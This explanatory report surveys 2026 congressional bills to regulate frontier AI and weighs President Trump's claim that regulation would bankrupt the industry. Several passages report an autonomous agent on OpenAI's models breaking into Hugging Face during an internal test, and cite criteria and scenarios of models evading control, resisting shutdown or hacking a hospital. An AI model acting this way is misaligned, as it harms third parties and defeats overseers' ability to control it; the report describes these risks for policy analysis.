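# Proposals in Congress to Regulate Frontier AI, and the Claim That They Would Drive the Industry out of Business

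## What is frontier AI, and how would Congress regulate it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. To train a model, a developer uses computers to run a vast body of text, code and other data through it and adjust its weights, which are billions of numerical parameters, until the output improves. The developer then sells access to the model or releases it as an open-weight model, publishing the weights so that anyone can download and run it. Frontier models are improving quickly. Two years ago the public knew AI mainly as a help with simple research and pictures, while today's frontier models solve complex, multistep problems on their own, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

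Training at this level costs so much that few companies attempt it. The main ones in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. In September 2026, the heads of all five and of the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump.

Congress had by then begun to consider binding rules. In July OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI, and two days later House members introduced two bills on frontier AI. In September several of the industry's own leaders called for a slower pace of development, but Trump dismissed them. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* quotes his post of September 14, in which he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever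 called for regulation that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Whether regulation would do so depends largely on how strong it is. The proposals range from a duty to publish a safety plan to a permanent ban on the most powerful systems, and they differ in which companies they would cover.

### Which models and companies a law would cover

A statute needs a more precise test than "the best models", so that a company can tell whether the law covers it. The bills in Congress use computing power, revenue or capability, sometimes in combination.

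The FRONTIER Act, one of the two House bills of July, covers a general-purpose model if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would need about 116 days of continuous running to reach that total. (The bill's text prints the figure as "10✖26", which literally means 260; the summary gives the intended number.) Developers know their computing budget before they start, so the test is easy to apply. But computing power is only an indirect measure of danger, and as methods improve, a developer can get the same abilities from fewer operations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets a Commerce Department official raise the threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous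 model trained with fewer operations could fall outside the law.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which used revenue as the main test for which companies would be "large frontier developers" and carry heavier duties. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* gives the draft's threshold as $500 million. A revenue test spares start-ups and university laboratories, and accountants can check it, but it misses a laboratory that has billions from investors and little revenue. The July bill narrowed that gap by lowering the revenue threshold to $50 million and adding a second condition, at least $1 billion of spending on AI development. Both sums are measured over three years.

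The other July bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, shows the gap more plainly. It would cover a system only if the computing for its training cost over $100 million and the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill, began during an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. An unreleased model earns nothing from customers, so the bill would probably not have applied.

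A definition based on capability comes closest to what legislators fear. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, would define a forbidden system by what it can do. Its criteria include speeding up AI research, entering secured computer systems without authorization and continuing to run when a person tries to shut it down, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This test is hard to apply because nobody can be certain what a model can do until someone has built and tested it. The test may also cover more than the sponsors intend. An OpenAI agent has already entered another company's systems, so if any one criterion were enough, the ban could extend to models that companies run today.

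### The tools, from mild to strict

Having settled whom it covers, a law can ask little of them or a great deal. The tools in the current proposals run roughly in this order:

- Disclosure obliges a developer to publish its plan for managing severe risks and what it found when it assessed each model.
- Incident reporting obliges it to tell the government when something goes seriously wrong, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model.
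- An outside audit brings in an independent party to check that the developer follows its own plan. In the stricter version an independent verification organization, a private body that the government licenses, also judges whether the plan is good enough.
- Liability makes the developer pay for harm that its model causes.
- Licensing forbids the release of a model until the government approves it.
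- A halting order suspends or restricts the development, release or operation of a particular model that the government considers dangerous.
- A ban forbids a whole class of systems. Under the Sanders–Casar bill the government could break up a company that built superintelligence, and its executives could face decades in prison, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

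The ranking is only approximate. Liability may cost a company anywhere from nothing to billions of dollars, depending on its care and luck. Licensing delays every new model a little, whereas a halting order may never be issued, but can force a company to withdraw a product that customers already pay for. The word "license" also causes confusion, since the FRONTIER Act would license auditors but would not require models to be approved.

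Most bills combine several regulatory tools. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) singles out three serious proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act in the Senate and the SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government some power to block dangerous models. Only the MONITOR Act would require approval for every advanced model before release, and the SAFE AI Act has the most ambitious liability rule. The department already has a body that evaluates models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but it exists by a decision of the Commerce Secretary rather than under its own statute.

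Some states already have the mildest of these tools in law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI. One of the hardest questions in the negotiations has been preemption, or whether a federal law should override such state laws.

### How a bill becomes law

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft. Sponsors of large bills often circulate such drafts for comment before introducing legislation. LawAI, a legal research group, described this one as a way to start a conversation and get feedback.

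Members introduce a bill by formally filing it. The bill then gets a number, and the chamber refers it to the committees that handle its subject. The June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees if filed whole, so Obernolte and Trahan split it up. They introduced the part on frontier models on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which went first to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

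A committee may hold hearings, amend the bill and vote on whether to send it on, or it may do nothing, which is how most bills end. The House Science Committee moved quickly on its share of the package and in June approved Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, counted eleven AI bills that had cleared committee by mid-September.

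The bill then goes to the floor, where the whole chamber votes. A simple majority passes a bill in the House, but the majority party's leaders largely decide which bills get a vote. In the Senate, opponents can usually hold a bill up unless 60 of the 100 senators agree to end debate. Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president, and it becomes law if he signs it. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A bill that the president neither signs nor returns within ten days, not counting Sundays, becomes law without his signature. But if Congress has adjourned and so prevented its return, the bill dies, which can happen to bills passed in the last days of a session.

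This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill still unfinished then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it gets a new number and starts over, without any committee approvals it had won. Sanders has said he will reintroduce his ban in January. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, a month before this Congress ends, and presumably meant it as an opening position for the next one.

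### Where matters stood in early December 2026

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI. In September, Obernolte said that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and that Congress could combine the pieces of the package into one bill for a floor vote in December. As of November 24, he still hoped to pass his summer legislation before the new Congress met, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) in the Russian business daily Vedomosti. Trahan has meanwhile rewritten the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, Hashim and colleagues noted on December 4. AP reported the same day that several bills and drafts were circulating without a clear consensus on what a final law should contain. Neither account mentions a floor vote on a frontier bill.

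Bills that affect the AI industry without regulating its models have reached the floor. On September 16 the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which concerns who pays when data centers need a bigger electricity grid, and Senate Democrats then blocked it on a vote of 57 to 43, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). On December 1 the House sent Trump an energy permitting bill. Its opponents complained that it had skipped the usual committee hearings in the Senate, according to Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026). The permitting bill suggests that, when its leaders want to, Congress can still move fast in a lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the new Congress. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat and co-author of the AI Kill Switch Act, has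 argued that his bill could pass in those weeks. With no agreed text and a month left, a comprehensive frontier law before January looks unlikely.

The November 3 election changes who sets the agenda in Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the Democratic majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats will chair the committees, and Hakeem Jeffries of New York is in line to replace Speaker Mike Johnson, who said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. Democrats also have some reason to think voters want action. In one exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56% of respondents called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

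With these numbers, Democrats could pass a bill in the House, but even if they all held firm, they would need four Republican senators to end debate in the Senate. To override a veto, they would need eleven Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Some Republicans are interested. Celeste Maloy of Utah is a co-author of the SAFE AI Act, and Nathaniel Moran of Texas wrote the AI Kill Switch Act with Lieu. But a handful of co-sponsors is far fewer than an override requires, so a strict bill probably needs Trump's signature.

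Trump favors what he calls "self-policing" and has resisted anything that might slow the industry, though he has not ruled out every federal law. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court. In March the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The three leading bills in Congress have moved away from overriding state laws, and none would now override a stronger one. A compromise would have to settle whether federal law overrides state law, as well as how strict the federal rules should be.

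The milder measures are more likely to pass. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both the large developers and the safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing. Nobody has reported similar agreement on licensing. A permanent ban on superintelligence would need a two-thirds majority, and its sponsors show no sign of having one.

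## Who says regulation would ruin the industry, and what do they claim?

President Trump is the most prominent person to say that regulation would ruin the industry, and a strict federal law would probably need his signature. His allies mostly predict milder effects, such as slower progress or a Chinese lead, and Trump's own wording has shifted over the past year.

### Trump's claim, from 2025 to November 2026

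Trump made an early version of the claim, about growth, in November 2025, when he posted that "overregulation by the States is threatening to undermine this Growth Engine", meaning investment in AI, according to Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025). At that time he blamed state legislatures and wanted Congress to set a single federal standard.

In an interview that Punchbowl News published on August 7, 2026, Trump said that Congress wanted to regulate the AI industry "out of business". Rozen (2026), in *Trump says Congress wants to regulate AI industry ‘out of business’*, quotes only those three words, so it is hard to tell whether Trump had a particular bill in mind. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act had been introduced two weeks earlier, and neither had advanced. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act wanted a way to turn AI systems off, which is a much narrower aim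 than closing the industry. Three days before the interview appeared, five Democratic senators had urged Trump to work with Congress on permanent safety testing for frontier models. They complained that "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American systems were making Chinese ones look cheaper and more predictable, according to Mint's *Trump accuses Congress of seeking to regulate AI industry ‘out of business’*.

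The best-known version of this claim is Trump's September 14 post on his platform Truth Social, two days after the head of Anthropic called for slower development. Trump wrote that the regulation the industry's leaders wanted, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Stan (2026), in *‘I am the Hoax Buster’*, reports that the same post dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a hoax.

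The condition in that sentence leaves open the possibility that a weaker law would not ruin anyone. His other remarks that week were also less absolute than the post. In Ireland on September 13 he said "we can put guardrails, we can do this and that", according to KNBA's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'* reports that the next day, at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles, he said the country had to act prudently but "that doesn't mean we're going to stop an industry".

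Trump returned to the subject on September 28, the day after he had dinner with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He said that "if you're going to seek regulation, they can put you out of business", according to the transcript that TIME (2026) published on October 1. The change from his earlier "will" to "can" made the danger sound more like a power that officials might use than a cost that companies could not bear. He preferred to rely on prosecutors. He called the Department of Justice his "guardrail" and added, "I don't have to destroy the industry", according to News' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026). He also said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, which would give it a direct interest in their profits, according to The Next Web's *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*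 (2026).

The day after the interview, Trump announced the Accord, under which the companies are to "self-police". This includes both internal and external reviews of the technology, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump evidently does not think outside review is ruinous in itself, but he objects to Congress making it compulsory.

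In November, after his party had lost both chambers, Trump sounded more flexible. In an interview broadcast on November 8, he told CBS's *60 Minutes* "I don't mind guardrails" but said he did not want rules that put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. He no longer warned of bankruptcy. Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* reports that, when asked, he said he would work with Democrats on AI safety.

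Trump has said yes to safeguards in general but has not named any legal duty that he would accept. He had already allowed for guardrails in September, and later that month the Senate majority leader, John Thune, described him as "not really dug in" against them (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). When the *60 Minutes* interviewer asked for one thing he would like to do with a Democratic majority, Trump chose immigration (CBS News, 2026, *60 Minutes Transcript*). On November 20 he threatened to veto Democrats' bills, the Greek news site Enikos reported.

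### Allies who predict slower progress

Speaker Mike Johnson's position is the closest to Trump's among elected Republicans. He told Congress not to rush because otherwise "we will lose the race to China", KNBA reports. He also warned that legislatures tend to respond with "red tape and hyper regulation", according to Business Standard, but he did not predict that companies would close.

Vice President JD Vance was suspicious of the companies' motives. He told reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about AI firms begging the government to regulate them and that it seemed "a bit of a Trojan horse". But according to Business Standard, he also said the administration wanted to regulate the technology smartly. Vance's worry is hard to reconcile with Trump's, because a person who expects regulation to bankrupt an industry would be unlikely to suspect that industry of using regulation as a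 trick.

David Sacks, the technology investor who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the AI companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. He wrote that he would support that decision, but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He objects to companies asking the government to impose a slower pace, but he does not seem to think that slowing down would itself ruin the industry.

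Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use, has called the risks of AI overblown. Trump called Huang on September 14 while Huang was on stage at the All-In Summit, and the two agreed that there was too much alarm. Huang has a commercial interest, since slower AI development could reduce chip sales, but his argument about regulation is modest. According to ArcaMax, he was saying in late 2025 that China's streamlined rules gave Beijing an advantage over the United States, where companies faced the prospect of different rules in each state. A federal law could address that complaint if it replaced the state laws.

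Brad Gerstner, who heads the investment firm Altimeter Capital, called warnings about the risks of AI "hyperbolic scare tactics" that hid a political agenda, according to CBN, but that remark includes no forecast of what a law would cost. Business Standard reports that stocks slipped on the morning of September 14 because slower construction of data centers could reduce demand for chips and building materials. Traders seem to have expected suppliers to lose some sales, which is far less serious than the collapse of the industry.

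Some of the industry's money has gone into elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It campaigns for one national framework instead of a patchwork of state laws, and it warns that bad rules would slow innovation and help China. So even the best-funded opponents of strict rules ask for some kind of federal law. On the other side, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

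### The company heads who asked for a slower pace

On Saturday, September 12, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay that called on companies and governments to slow the improvement of AI's capabilities. According to Business Standard, his two main reasons were that AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over "the entire internet" and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wanted international cooperation, and he wanted laboratories to bring in outside evaluators to report incidents and track safety practices. KNBA reports that Anthropic would admit such evaluators even if its rivals did not.

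Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said the same day that they shared Amodei's concerns. Altman went further, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and telling *Fortune* that he would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. He conceded that slowing down had drawbacks but said it was well worth it. He also asked the American government for help with "international coordination".

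These requests are milder than Trump's description of them. Placing evaluators inside a laboratory would resemble the audits in the FRONTIER Act, and a treaty with China would restrain foreign rivals as well as American firms. Neither is close to licensing or a ban. Trump asked why business leaders would want regulation that, if strong, would bankrupt them, and part of the answer is that they expected their companies to survive the regulation they requested.

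### Why would an industry ask for rules at all?

Even mild rules cost companies something, so part of Trump's puzzle remains. The company heads may be sincerely afraid. Altman said he would put off his company's stock market listing, which can raise billions of dollars. The offers also included outside evaluation, which may reveal things a company would rather keep quiet. These offers don't prove what anyone privately believes, but they are odd choices for people who think the danger is invented.

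Sacks offered a less flattering explanation. He told the companies that they "face massive product-liability exposure" if their products make a truly damaging cyberattack possible, and that they should not pretend to be acting only from altruism. He may well be right about the exposure. A company that fears lawsuits over a disaster its product could cause has a financial reason to take the danger seriously, so his explanation is compatible with the first.

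Another answer is that each company wants a restraint but would fall behind its competitors if it adopted one alone. Suppose two laboratories would both prefer to spend three more months testing each new model. If only one does, the other releases first and takes its customers, so neither waits. If a law makes both wait, each can do the extra testing without losing customers to the other. Altman's reference to competitive pressure fits this account.

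Sacks's retort that nobody needs permission to slow down is fair for steps that a company can take alone without a serious disadvantage, such as admitting evaluators, which Anthropic has promised to do. It is weaker for the pace of development, because the company that stops first loses the most. An American law would solve this problem only among the companies it covers. It could not make a Chinese laboratory wait, which is presumably why both Amodei and Altman spoke of international cooperation.

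The last answer is that regulation can give a company an advantage over its rivals, which is probably what Vance meant by a Trojan horse. A company with a large legal department can absorb the fixed cost of an audit more easily than a start-up can, and may welcome a rule that burdens its competitors much more. Whether the current bills would work this way depends largely on their thresholds.

One company can have all of these motives. Its leaders could have any of them without expecting ruin, and they know their costs better than Trump does. Their support is therefore some evidence against his prediction, though not strong evidence. They cannot control what Congress writes once they have asked for a law, so a company that favors audits may face licensing months later.

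### Five claims to test

"Out of business" covers several predictions that need different evidence, and one could come true without the others. For example, China could gain ground while every American developer stayed profitable, or start-ups could fail while the largest companies grew.

1. Large developers would close. This is the literal meaning of "bankruptcy". For it to be true, the cost of compliance, including audits, delay and legal exposure, would have to exceed what a company could pay from revenue, pass on to customers or raise from investors. A cost that merely lowers profits is not enough.

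2. The government could shut a company down. Here the danger is a power, as in Trump's remark to TIME, and a company could face it even if routine compliance cost almost nothing. The evidence lies in the legal text: who may issue a halting order, on what grounds, for how long, and whether a court can review it. It also matters how much of a company's income depends on the model in question. The government has some of this power already, since the Trump administration temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, as Business Standard notes.

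3. Small firms would be driven out. This could happen if a law covered start-ups directly, or if it covered only large developers but restricted the open-weight models on which many small firms build. The thresholds in each bill are the place to start.

4. Work would move abroad, or China would win. Moving abroad helps a company only if the law applies to where it trains a model and not to where it sells it. Trump has claimed that Google is building data centers in Finland because permits are too hard to get in the United States, but Stan points out that he cited no statement from Google. That complaint would in any case concern building permits, which the frontier bills do not govern. Trump has also threatened American companies with heavy financial penalties if they build data centers abroad, Enikos reports. A Chinese victory is a separate matter. It depends on how far ahead American developers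 are, how long a rule would delay them, and whether China restrains its own. Trump told *60 Minutes* that "China has no guardrails", as quoted in Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. His interviewer replied, in Lautier's account, that Beijing did have the guardrails of a totalitarian state.

5. Growth would suffer. AI construction has accounted for a large share of American economic growth in Trump's second term, according to Business Standard, so a law that stopped it would hurt people far outside the industry. The test is how much investment a given rule would cancel, as opposed to postpone or redirect, and whether it would prevent losses that would otherwise reduce growth, such as the damage from a large cyberattack.

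## What would the three leading bills require?

All three leading bills would let the government block a dangerous model. They differ most in how they treat a model that nobody has shown to be dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would let the company release it after publishing a report, the MONITOR Act would make the company wait for approval, and the SAFE AI Act would have government staff test it first.

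### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the July bill, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it. The lowest tier covers any company that has begun training a model above the computing threshold. A "large" developer also meets the bill's tests of revenue and AI spending. For a "very large" developer, those tests rise to more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over three years. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the Alliance for a Better Future praised this design for putting oversight "where it's actually needed".

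Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

- The model gives help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
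- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The definition also doesn't cover biased answers, lost jobs or most other everyday complaints about AI.

The Commerce Secretary would appoint a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security as the regulator. This official would have 180 days to write rules on what safety plans must contain, how to license independent verification organizations ("verifiers"), and which changes to a model or plan are big enough to trigger new duties.

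Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially changed model. The report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions, the results of risk assessments, and outsiders' role in those assessments. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but the Under Secretary gets the full version. The developer also has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model, and 24 hours to alert law enforcement if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Hugging Face breach would probably have counted as a loss of control. The reporting duty has no exception for unreleased models, so it would cover the kind of accident that the AI Kill Switch Act would probably miss.

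**Duties of large developers.** A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety plan, which the bill calls a frontier AI framework. The plan explains how the company tests for dangerous abilities, how it protects its weights, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The company chooses its own risk thresholds. Each year an outside auditor checks whether the company has followed the plan, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. Every three months the company must send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

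Large developers must also register and pay a fee, and they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current registration. Unlike a typical licensing rule, the provision gives the Under Secretary no grounds to reject a company, and the form requires only names, addresses, owners and contacts. The fine for a lapse is $10,000 a day, which is small for a company that has spent a billion dollars on AI.

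**Duties of very large developers.** These companies must also hire a verifier to judge whether the safety plan is good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Because the test sets no fixed limit on risk, a model expected to bring great advances in medicine could pass at a level of risk that would disqualify a less useful one.

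A verifier sees unredacted records and can question staff. At least every six months, it must report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company then has 14 days to explain how it will correct any faults, and the verifier has another seven to judge whether the corrections are adequate. The bill itself does not require the company to accept the verifier's recommendations, though the Under Secretary's rules could make corrections compulsory in some circumstances. The verifier also cannot stop a release. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who decides what to do.

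Congress would thus leave the technical standards largely to the verifiers, which would each propose their own tests when applying for a license. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers this a strength because the methods can change as the models do. The weakness is that a company hires its own verifier and may look for a lenient one. To counter this, the bill would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry. A verifier would also lose its license if the models it had assessed fell short, unless it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate correction and been ignored. But the bill would also shield verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a disaster, which would give them less reason to be careful.

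**Halting orders.** The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could cover the whole model or only particular customers or uses. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two stages. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. The Secretary must normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too imminent. A final order needs written findings, lasts 90 days and can be renewed only with a new finding.

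The company could demand a quick hearing, and the Secretary would have to justify the order there. The company could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so willfully would be a crime.

The word "imminent" may restrain the Secretary less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". On a literal reading, "present or impending" describes the risk, and the catastrophe itself could be years away. A court might well read the provision more strictly.

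The same section would also limit federal officials, who could restrict a frontier model on catastrophic-risk grounds only under its terms. Any such ban would need stated reasons and an expiry date. When the Trump administration temporarily banned one of Anthropic's models, no frontier AI statute set the terms.

**Penalties, lawsuits and state law.** Breaking the transparency, audit or verification rules would carry a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each further day would count as a new violation. The U.S. attorney general and the attorneys general of states that had opted in could also ask a court to order compliance. Trahan's office lists no new right for victims to sue a developer. Generally applicable state laws would remain in force, so people could presumably still bring ordinary negligence suits. But states could not impose new transparency, auditing or incident-reporting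 obligations for catastrophic risk. This restriction is aimed at the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

**Starting dates.** If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, the Under Secretary's rules would be due by August 28 and the companies' safety plans by March 1, 2028. The duty to hire a verifier would begin a year after the government licensed the first verifier able to take on a client. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to issue the rules and that first license came the same day, very large developers would have until late August 2028, almost eighteen months after the signing. Slower licensing would push that date back.

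### Trahan's revision

On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a new version that reverses the July bill's treatment of state laws. It would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does and override weaker ones, Broadband Breakfast reported. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three bills. It still relies on verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan may also have changed the July bill's deadlines, thresholds and fines.

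The change on state law is large for developers. Under the July bill, companies would have accepted federal duties in exchange for escaping a growing set of state ones. Under the revision, they would still have the federal duties and could also face stricter rules in California or New York. This may be one reason Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though he and Trahan are still talking.

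The change meets a main criticism from the advocacy group ARI, which objected that the July bill would override state safeguards. ARI also complained that whistleblowers had no way to report a violation. That is only partly fair, because the July text lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially, and an employee could presumably do the same. But a company can break its safety plan for months without an incident, and the reporting channel would not protect the employee's job.

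Frontier developers already face part of what FRONTIER would require. The White House's SI Force has told them to hire external safety auditors by December 31, Hashim and colleagues report. The July bill would go further for the largest companies, whose verifiers would need a government license and would report directly to the Under Secretary.

### The MONITOR Act

Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act to oversee what he called the most advanced and most dangerous AI development, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Its central rule would bar developers from releasing an advanced model before the government approves it. Verifiers would test the model, as under FRONTIER, but the government would decide whether to approve it. Stronger state laws would stay in force.

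Under FRONTIER, a company can release its model if no official acts. MONITOR requires a license first, so a regulator that is short of staff or slow to answer can hold up a harmless model without finding fault with it. Much would depend on how long the regulator may take and what happens if it misses its deadline. Hashim and colleagues' short summary gives neither, nor does it give MONITOR's coverage threshold, fines or starting date.

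They also point out that MONITOR would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, licensing, the bill's strictest feature, would be less of a change for the industry than it sounds. Companies that now depend on case-by-case decisions could at least appeal to a statute. But the licensing requirement would be harder to end than the current informal practice, which a president can drop at any time, because only Congress or a court could remove it.

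Schiff has publicly talked about oversight that starts before release. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas and said the law should require them. In October he asked for "protocols and monitors" to ensure frontier models develop safely, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. MONITOR's verifiers might well work inside a company, but only the SAFE AI Act would certainly put evaluators there.

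### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The outline would require frontier laboratories to have safety plans, report incidents and be more open, with civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs described the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning states could set stricter rules.

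Hashim and colleagues judge the draft the strongest of the three bills, and its provisions support that judgment. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model both before internal use and before release. The models would have to meet government safety standards. If a model still seemed unacceptably dangerous, the Commerce Secretary could block its release.

Testing before internal use addresses risks that arise before release, which a license required only for release does not cover. Such a license would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face breach. A test before internal use might have caught the problem, but the breach began during a test, so evaluators would need a secure place to run their tests.

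**Limits on the pace of development.** The draft would also let CAISI require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" of their models, or limits on the inputs to development, presumably including computing power. CAISI could separately require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors without people directing the work.

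This provision comes closer than any other part of the three bills to the slower pace that Amodei and Altman asked for in September, and it could do as much harm to a company's plans as any other if officials used it heavily. A tight limit could leave a developer with expensive chips that it is not allowed to use fully, though a loose one might never affect anyone. Growth in capabilities is also difficult to measure, since a model may improve greatly at programming but hardly at all at other tasks, and CAISI would have to decide which improvements count. A limit on computing power would be easier to check but has the same weakness as FRONTIER's computing threshold.

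**Liability.** The SAFE AI rule would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to collect prices from public websites, and the agent breaks into a hospital's computers on its own initiative. Under ordinary negligence law, the hospital would generally have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is hard when nobody fully understands why the agent did it. The SAFE AI rule would base liability on what the model did, so the hospital might not need to prove carelessness, depending on the final wording.

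Under this rule, a developer whose models caused no damage would owe nothing, but one whose agent damaged thousands of businesses could owe more than any fine in the July FRONTIER bill. The rule would also give companies a reason to test thoroughly even where a federal standard is weak or out of date.

**Halting orders and starting dates.** The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately. Jacobs' office says this power is for models that "pose a serious and immediate danger", and it promises due process. Most other measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. If the draft, the strongest of the three bills, were signed on March 1, 2027, most of it would not apply until September 2028. FRONTIER's verifiers might not start much sooner and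 could easily start later.

### One model under three bills

A hypothetical company has earned $8 billion and spent $20 billion on AI over the past three years. In January it starts training Heron, a model far above the 10²⁶ threshold. It wants its own engineers to use Heron from June and customers to have it on September 1. In this example, each bill is fully in force and FRONTIER keeps its July terms.

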